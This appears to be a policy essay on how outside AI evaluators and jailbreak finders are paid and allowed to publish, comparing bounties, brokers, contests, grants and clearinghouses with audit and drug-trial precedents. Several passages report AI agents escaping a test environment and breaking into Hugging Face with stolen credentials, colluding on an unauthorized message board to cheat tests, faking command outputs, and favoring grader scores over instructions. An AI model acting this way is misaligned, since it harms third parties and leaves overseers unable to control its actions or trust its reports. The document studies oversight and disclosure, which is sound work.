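METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found in its early pilots, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asks people not to call them audits. By 2025 METR could publish a detailed report on GPT-5, with OpenAI's approval. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the report left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

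Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with information about how the companies used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

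However, each company could still withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst private reports left, readers would see four fairly reassuring results and no sign that anyone had left. METR named four participants, but outsiders cannot tell whether any others joined and withdrew.

METR also acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because it wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR received no fee, but its need for the companies' cooperation in its next assessment seems to have been enough to cause this restraint.

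### Apollo, FAR.AI and the UK institute

Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and someone has to argue for lowering it.

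Apollo has still published findings that OpenAI might have preferred to avoid. One joint project showed that models could increasingly favor what the grader would score highly over users' instructions as a kind of reward-based training continued.

In November 2026 Apollo began a four-month pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms, which are fairly strong. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

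Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". That right would have helped with the silent exits from METR's pilot, because readers who know that something is missing can place slightly less trust in the rest.

FAR.AI has more standing than an independent jailbreaker, but not much more control over what developers do with its findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. They also write that, in their experience, getting a jailbreak to the right team has taken personal contacts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether developers pay FAR.AI for its pre-release testing, though a developer could treat a paid or an unpaid tester this way.

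The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, so no developer can cut off its income. But it too relies on developers' permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart as voluntary.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. The public learned that safeguards were improving and that all of them could still fail, but because the institute didn't name the two models, customers couldn't use the result to choose the safer product.

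### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

Evaluators can also agree to keep the payment secret. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems for testing AI models. The first versions of its paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work. Epoch disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

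Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, but not a set that Epoch held back. It had agreed verbally not to train models on the material it could see.

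Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had. They may have objected less to the money than to giving one company an advantage. Either way, secrecy about a funder can make people more reluctant to contribute again.

OpenAI's funding did not stop Epoch from later publishing a result that was awkward for OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power.

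### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

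Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact for the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies.

The two sides disagree about why:

- **OpenAI's account.** The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".
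- **The researchers' account.** Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say he did his best to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation.

The other two cases had less to do with METR. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI models' reasoning, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

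OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge whether it had good grounds. The claim that Korbak lost his job because of contact with METR depends on his memory of a conversation. But his account is specific, and OpenAI's public statements are too general to refute it.

OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, though the letter warned that it might use the firings to justify doing so. On October 22 METR published a study of weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, lists METR among four organizations that will work inside the company. But the new program offers narrower access than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety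 researchers think the program falls far short.

The other fear in the letter is harder to check. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to a developer's staff, and an employee who has just seen METR's main contact lose his job may say less to the next evaluator. Evaluators would then find less, even if every contract let them publish everything they found.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

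The best experiment on paying examiners was done on factory pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions, so each plant chose and paid the firm that checked it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, picked at random, over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

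For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers later repeated a sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the true figure was 59% according to the repeat measurements. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

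This is strong evidence that an auditor hired by the company it examines can produce badly distorted results. It doesn't show that the fee alone was responsible, because the experiment changed how auditors were paid, chosen and checked, all at the same time. METR's arrangements match only the change in payment. No company pays it, but each company still decides whether to give it access, and nobody can routinely repeat its tests on an unreleased model.

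Gujarat's emissions readings also had a true value that a second engineer could check the same week, whereas experts disagree about how to measure whether an AI model would deceive its developer. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator and mostly had no public reputation to protect. An AI evaluator caught slanting its results would lose the trust it depends on for donations and contracts. I therefore expect less outright falsehood than in Gujarat, and more of the quiet omissions that METR itself has described.

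### Publication limits in drug trials

Medicine has dealt with this publication problem for longer. Drug companies pay doctors to run trials, and the contracts often say who may publish the results.

*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) compared the protocols of 44 Danish trials from the mid-1990s with the resulting articles. Forty of the protocols restricted publication. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned these restrictions. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda et al., 2016) examined 647 later protocols for company-sponsored trials. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the company the right to review or block manuscripts.

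These studies count contract clauses, but a company may never use a veto it holds. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) came closer to measuring what goes unpublished. Turner and colleagues searched the medical journals for each of 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator.

| Regulator's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
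|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies, the authors or the journals were responsible for the gap between the published results and the full results, so contracts may explain only part of it.

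The count was possible because the regulator had a list of the trials, including the failures. There is no public list of the evaluations that AI developers commission, so nobody can do the same count for AI. For many trials, American law now also requires public posting of the results and a statement of whether an agreement restricts the lead investigator from discussing them. A similar statement would be easy to attach to an AI evaluation, and Apollo's right to explain its limits already serves much the same purpose.

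The comparison with drug trials is weaker on timing and danger. A drug stays on the market for decades, so a result published two years late can still change how doctors use it. A trial report rarely helps anyone cause harm, while an evaluation of a model's biology skills might.

### Current rules on independence and publication

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, comes closest to protecting evaluators. It expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they search but can't find a qualified one. Developers send the evaluators' reports to the European AI Office, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But they have this control only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict NDA can still prevent publication.

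California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It doesn't give those evaluators a right to publish anything themselves.

The remaining standards are voluntary. METR contributed to two of them, STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. OpenAI set out its own seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. They include time for the company to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This works like an embargo only if the time is limited.

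### Findings that only insiders can make

Defenders of confidential access can argue that the public loses nothing when an evaluator signs an NDA, because without the access there would be no finding. The Hugging Face investigation supports them, since no outsider could have discovered what it found by using ChatGPT. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their raw reasoning. The investigators found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of their own commands.

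OpenAI did not pay for the work, but its agreement with the investigators limited them to studying how the agents behaved. They were not to assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. Nearly all their data came from one week in July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards in training since May.

The reply is right about findings like these, but it leaves out what the same evaluators might have published if they had spent their time on public models. Suppose a group publishes 10 findings a year from public models. It then moves half its staff inside a developer, where they make 12 findings a year and are allowed to publish four. The public gets five findings from the staff outside and four from those inside, one fewer than before. If the contract allowed the group to publish six of the 12, the public would get 11, one more than before.

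The four inside findings may well be more valuable than the five they replaced, especially if they concern an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But access can also make evaluators more guarded about everything else. Under METR's rules, a researcher who has seen an unreleased model can't speak as freely as one who has seen nothing secret, and has to be careful even with general remarks about what AI can do.

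## Ways of paying that keep findings public

An evaluator who has seen an unreleased model has to keep some things secret, whoever pays, but someone who tests a public model has much less to protect. Several ways of paying that person leave the findings public, and most of them come from software security.

| Design | Who pays | What earns the reward | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
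| Bounty with an expiring embargo | The developer | A report that meets the criteria | The finder, once the embargo ends |
| Broker that publishes | A security company | A flaw the broker wants to buy | The broker, by its own deadline |
| Salaried team | An employer | Doing the job, whatever turns up | The team, by a fixed deadline |
| Prize for published work | A contest sponsor | Winning with a public write-up | The contest rules |
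| Grant | A government, charity or company | A promising proposal | The researcher, unless the grant says otherwise |
| Credit without cash | Nobody | A valid report | The organization that receives the report |

### Bounties with an end date

The smallest change to today's AI bounties would be to put an end date in the NDA. The developer would still pay for reports that met its criteria, and finders could publish after that date whether or not the developer had fixed the problem.

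An end date wouldn't stop bounties from diverting effort, because hunters would still spend their hours on the company's chosen target. It might help motivation a little, since a hunter who later writes up the finding without extra pay can still look generous.

AI developers already set disclosure deadlines for flaws they find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that, for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, the company aims to share details after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. For flaws reported before then, the deadline is 90 days. Anthropic may give a software maker 14 more days if it is making progress, and generally holds back full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Anthropic's own weapons-related bounty sets no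 end date for researchers' confidentiality.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is more cautious. OpenAI sets no strict timeline and usually waits for the software maker's consent before publishing. But it keeps the right to publish without consent if, for example, the maker doesn't respond or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. The published terms of OpenAI's biology bounty don't give participants a right to publish without consent. OpenAI also says it generally won't join bug bounty programs when it reports flaws to others, though it doesn't say why.

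A universal jailbreak may well need an embargo longer than thirty days, but that doesn't justify an indefinite one.

The main burden would fall on the developer, which would have to answer questions about a flaw on a date it hadn't chosen, perhaps before it had a fix. It might also fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and backed away after a public outcry.

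### Brokers that publish

HackerOne and Bugcrowd work for the companies whose products contain the flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, owned by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers for itself and then reports them, as TechTarget explains. The company whose product has the flaw isn't involved in the sale, so it can't make silence a condition of payment.

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* normally gives a company 120 days to patch a flaw the Initiative has bought. If the company doesn't answer within five business days, the Initiative tries again and may then go through an intermediary. If there is still no answer, it can publish 15 business days after the first contact. If 120 days pass without a fix or a reasonable explanation, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory that tells users how to protect themselves. The Initiative promises never to keep a purchased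 flaw quiet because a company doesn't want to fix it.

The Zero Day Initiative gives a company less time for its second attempt if its first patch was faulty. The company has 30 days if the flaw is critical and attackers are exploiting it or about to, 60 days for other serious flaws if the first patch offers some protection, and 90 days for the rest. According to *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches*, the Initiative also shortened its main deadline from 180 days to 120, which helped companies fix flaws faster. That is the Initiative's own account, but it agrees with the economic models in which a deadline speeds up patching.

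Trend Micro has a commercial reason to pay for the Zero Day Initiative. When the Initiative notifies a company of a flaw, Trend Micro may send its own customers filters that block attacks on the flaw. It describes the filters only in very general terms, according to the Initiative's *Frequently asked questions*, which makes it harder to work out what the flaw is. VulnCheck, another security firm, goes further. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, customers may receive details of a flaw while everyone else waits up to 120 days, with no extensions.

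Brokers do little to stop payment from crowding out free sharing, because a researcher who can sell a flaw may feel foolish giving it away. They also draw researchers' effort toward the kinds of flaws that sell. The public loses less from these effects than it does under an NDA, because the flaws that researchers sell still become public.

A jailbreak broker of this kind would need customers who wanted early warning of jailbreaks. The most likely customers are businesses that build products on another company's model, since they could add their own filters before the developer fixed the model. But each extra customer would make a leak more likely, and a leaked biology jailbreak could do far more damage than most software flaws. Mozilla's 0DIN is the closest thing to such a broker today.

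### When a broker does worse than a public body

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares two kinds of intermediary in an economic model. A public body like CERT/CC takes reports from unpaid volunteers and warns all users. A broker pays for reports and passes them to its subscribers. In the model, the broker almost always does worse for society because it gains by leaking what it buys, even though paying should bring in more reports.

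A broker that sells protection against a flaw could profit from leaking it. Suppose an attack would cost each user $1,000 and has a 2% chance of happening while the flaw stays secret. Protection is then worth $20 to each user. If the broker leaks the details and the chance rises to 20%, protection is worth $200. The broker's subscribers are still safe, and everyone else has a much stronger reason to subscribe.

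The result also depends on what finders would do without payment. The market does worse when well-meaning finders would have volunteered their reports, because users who don't subscribe lose a warning they would have had for free. Kannan and Telang conclude that a federally funded body working for everyone's benefit would always do better than the market. Such a body could reward finders without selling subscriptions, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

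Real brokers seem to have behaved better than the one in the model. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used two years of security alerts to study flaws that went through a market. Attackers were no less likely to exploit these than other flaws, but they took longer to start and set off fewer alerts. In a later version of the work, Ransbotham and colleagues found that the risk of exploitation was lower too, so the result on risk looks less settled than the result on the number of alerts. Brokers also choose what to buy, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

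*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares security flaws that finders disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the potential targets, but it didn't change the total volume of attacks. This is a weak argument for permanent secrecy but a good one for an embargo, since early attacks are more likely to hit users who have no patch yet.

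### Salaries with a publication deadline

Google pays the researchers of Project Zero to look for flaws in widely used software, and the team publishes what it finds on a schedule it sets. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company patches a flaw within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so the details of a flaw patched on day 83 come out on day 113. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the company asks for a grace period and can have a patch ready within another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days to patch it instead of 90.

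The company does not have to agree to the deadline. Each report includes a notice that if no fix appears in time, "this bug report will become public at the deadline" (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week, giving the company, product, report date and deadline but no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial for Project Zero, wanted to shorten the wait between a supplier's fix and the update that users install. A chipmaker might repair a driver long before phone makers pass the repair on. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, as updated on November 3, 2026, listed flaws reported to Apple four days earlier, with a deadline of January 28. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change.

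An AI version of the list might have an entry for a universal biology jailbreak, reported to a named developer on May 1, with an account due on July 30. Attackers would learn from the entry that such a jailbreak exists, but this would rarely be news to them, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Customers and lawmakers would see how many known jailbreaks were open and for how long.

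A salary doesn't guarantee openness. Many companies pay security staff whose findings are never published, and Project Zero's findings come out because Google lets the team run a publication policy. Hiring an independent researcher under such a policy diverts her from her own projects, but the public still sees her work. A salary also avoids putting an insultingly small price on each finding, which could discourage her, although the psychology experiments give mixed evidence on flat payments.

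The team's main cost is wages, so it needs yearly funding from someone who doesn't insist on controlling the results. A developer could fund the team to test its rivals' models, but people would question the developer's motives. Charities might also fund it, since METR has shown that donors will give tens of millions of dollars for outside evaluation. Developers couldn't veto the team's reports, but they could close its accounts for breaking their usage policies. This risk is partly why *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for a new standard of protection for independent researchers.

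### Prizes for published work

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and offered ten prizes of $50,000 each to people who found new problems in it (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025, *Red-Teaming Challenge*). Teams had three weeks to submit up to five findings. Each team also had to submit a write-up of its strategy, how it discovered the problems and what it had learned. The findings stayed private until the deadline.

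Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI, and the others included people from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. They also scored the clarity of the report and, optionally, the quality of any code. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) noted that the contest rewarded people who shared open-source tools for others to build on.

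In its gpt-oss contest, OpenAI paid teams to publish their findings, which a bounty's NDA forbids. Teams that lost could publish too. Team Unit420 (2025), for example, put its scripts and a count of 43 vulnerabilities into the public domain and said that this complied with the contest's guidelines. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports more than 600 submissions and a closing workshop where 15 teams presented their work. With 600 submissions, OpenAI paid about $833 for each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants.

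The same figures look worse for an entrant, since an average team had about a one in 60 chance of winning. Somebody who needs the money would be better off with a broker, so contests like this probably suit researchers who also want the publicity. The contests divert effort only briefly. Crowding out is harder to predict because winners are paid for publishing, which makes publishing look less generous but also makes winning look more impressive.

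Contest organizers also have to decide when entrants share their work. The innovation researchers Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani compared two options in a programming contest on a computational biology problem. Some contestants had to disclose intermediate solutions during the contest, and others disclosed only at the end. Contestants who disclosed early focused more on improving approaches that already worked, but they experimented less and explored a narrower range of ideas. Red-teaming contests are meant to find problems nobody has thought of, so variety probably matters more there, and keeping entries private until the deadline makes sense. Early disclosure would suit a contest to build a better defense against a known attack.

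OpenAI's contest was an easy case for making findings public. The topics it listed were behaviors such as deception, sabotage and cheating on a task, and it didn't mention weapons. OpenAI also couldn't update copies of the model that people had already downloaded, so delaying publication until it had a fix would have done little good. A developer would be much more reluctant to run such a contest on its flagship model, and a contest on biology would have to let entrants leave prompts and outputs out of their published findings.

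Publication doesn't ensure anyone acts on a finding. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) praised OpenAI's invitation to outsiders but asked whether findings would lead to real changes or only to documentation. She also pointed out that OpenAI wanted new vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew about or had addressed.

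Sponsors outside AI safety have required openness more explicitly in their rules. DrivenData, which runs data science contests, has made an open-source license a condition of receiving prize money.

### Grants and public credit

A grant pays for research before the findings are known. The funder can require publication or leave the researcher free to publish, and a charitable funder has no product to protect. Rethink Priorities suggested combining grants with prizes. Participants would propose problems to explore, and the organizers would commit in advance to prizes for certain findings.

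HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* offers some support for paying for tools as well as individual flaws. In its simulation of the trade in unknown software flaws, paying for better discovery tools and techniques reduced attackers' stockpile more efficiently than bounties did, though bounties still helped, especially with less mature software. Tools are also easier to share than jailbreaks, because a testing program needn't contain a working attack on any particular model.

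Grants can still divert effort, as sponsorship may have done on GitHub. The funder also bears the risk that a grant produces nothing, so it may choose people it already knows. Public money is one possible source of grants. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 30 days to determine whether existing federal grants could fund advanced AI vulnerability detection.

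Giving researchers credit costs less than paying them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre once ran a pilot on HackerOne that gave people reputation points instead of money, as Tech Monitor reported. Praise didn't reduce motivation in Deci's early experiments, and nobody has to sign an NDA to earn points unless the program adds one. But fewer people may take part. The Stack's *NCSC looks to tap fresh blood for Vulnerability Research Initiative* makes this point about another of the center's schemes, which is unpaid and so may put off people who aren't driven by the mission. The lack of payment would probably also put off many of the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed.

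Credit works best when the credited reports are public. If nobody can read them, an employer can learn from a leaderboard that someone is productive, but not whether their work was any good.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep bounties and change the terms around them. They ask each developer to do four things now:

- **Narrow the NDA.** It would cover harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix, or once a reasonable period had passed. They could also tell governments, and other developers whose models had the same flaw.
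- **Publish the grading rules.** An expert in biosecurity, say, should be able to tell from the rules whether a jailbreak counts as severe. If the developer grades its own reports, an independent expert should ideally hear appeals. A developer that overruled the expert would need a senior executive to sign off, and the overruling would show up in published statistics.
- **Stay open all year.** Many hunters now have to wait for a program that runs for a month or two and covers one kind of attack.
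- **Share jailbreak data with other developers.** The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already allows this among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much they use it.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks that affect any company's model. It would check submitters' identities, grade reports by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay a bounty with money from participating developers. It would also publish statistics on how often and how badly each model failed, and how long fixes took.

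The narrower NDA would restore open sharing most directly, and a developer could adopt it immediately. Published grading rules would help bounty hunters decide whether a bounty is worth their time, which should reduce the effort wasted on reports that earn nothing.

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute set out ideas for "safeguard bypass" programs, with or without bounties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed the new AI bounties but warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. They wanted programs to have a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, and they wanted developers to deal with the weaknesses they could find themselves before inviting outsiders. They also warned, according to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI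 system developers*, that a developer without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle the reports it receives.

The officials left open how public such programs should be. In *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (quoted in Parsons, 2026), they suggested a hybrid in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access. Confidentiality terms could differ in the same way. Testers who saw a developer's internal information would sign a stricter agreement, and everyone else would accept only an embargo.

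### FLARE-AI and other shared channels

Parts of a clearinghouse already exist. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can write one report and choose who should get it. They drew on their survey of 12 reporting systems and on advice from 49 experts. The site has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and produces a file that other organizations' software can read. By default it keeps no copy. People can stay anonymous, which only three of the surveyed systems allowed.

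FLARE-AI is meant to reduce the time it takes to report a flaw to many organizations. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen of them might need a day or more to fill in all their forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool was still a demonstration when they launched it in July, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports through it. One was CERT/CC, whose experts review the reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure among the affected companies. They can also issue public notes about a flaw, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

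FLARE-AI doesn't pay for reports and can't make developers respond to them. But it requires no NDA, so people paid through a grant or salary could report their findings through it. Longpre and colleagues worry that a system that sends reports to many places at once could be abused, and that small developers may lack the staff to connect to it.

The same June executive order created a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, now called Gold Eagle and run by the Treasury. A month later, CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* described it as already receiving reports and ranking patches. Gold Eagle is meant to fix software flaws that people find using AI, not jailbreaks of the AI models themselves, but it shows that a government will fund coordination when it considers the danger serious enough.

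### One jailbreak, two routes

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder needs 12 days to fix it after hearing of it, Birch needs 34 and Cedar needs 69.

She could take the report to Alder's bounty, which has a 90-day embargo that doesn't allow her to tell other developers. Or she could take it to a clearinghouse, which spends six days checking and grading it, tells all three developers at the same time, and then starts a 90-day embargo.

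| | Alder's bounty | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Alder learns of it, then fixes it | Day 0, day 12 | Day 6, day 18 |
| Birch learns of it, then fixes it | Day 90, day 124 | Day 6, day 40 |
| Cedar learns of it, then fixes it | Day 90, day 159 | Day 6, day 75 |
| Researcher publishes an account | Day 90 | Day 96 |
| Who grades the finding | Alder | Independent experts |
| Who pays her | Alder | A fund from all three |

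Under both Alder's bounty and the clearinghouse, the public can read a general description of the method, without prompts or harmful outputs, after about three months. Under the bounty, though, attackers can read it while two models are still vulnerable, Birch's for another 34 days and Cedar's for another 69. The clearinghouse avoids this but leaves Alder's users at risk for six more days.

If Alder decides that the jailbreak isn't quite universal, the researcher earns nothing and still has to wait out the embargo. At the clearinghouse, Alder's opinion wouldn't settle whether the jailbreak is universal.

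If Alder's NDA had the exception that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, and the researcher wrote to Birch and Cedar on day 0, all three models would be safe by day 69, six days sooner than through the clearinghouse. This one clause would achieve nearly everything the clearinghouse does, provided that Birch and Cedar responded to her. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI suggests that they might not. If Cedar ignored the researcher until she published, its model would stay vulnerable until day 159, as before.

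### Paying for a clearinghouse

Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that trying out one safety bounty program would cost $50,000 to $500,000 and take one to six months of a manager's time. A permanent clearinghouse with experts in biology and cybersecurity would cost more, but the price is unlikely to stop the leading developers.

If AI companies fund a clearinghouse that also grades their failures, it has a conflict of interest. Pooling the payments should help, and the clearinghouse could also copy the random assignment of auditors and the repeat checks from the Gujarat audit experiment. But with only three or four large contributors, any one of them could threaten to withdraw its funding after a bad year. Public funding would remove that threat, and it did best in Kannan and Telang's model, but taxpayers would then be paying to test the products of very rich companies.

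Developers have other reasons to refuse. They would give up control over grading and timing, and their rivals would learn about flaws in their models. The published statistics could also hurt the reputations of those who joined. A developer with nine jailbreaks on the clearinghouse's list would look less safe than a competitor that stayed out and had none listed, even if the competitor's safeguards were worse.

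Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers would benefit too, from earlier warnings, shared fixes and fewer embarrassing surprises. They ask each company to say publicly that it will adopt a common severity scale if its competitors do. This conditional promise is easy to make and removes the fear of going first. It doesn't help if one large developer prefers to stay out. The others would then need the clearinghouse to list that company's jailbreaks too, which it could do without permission because people can send it reports about any public model.
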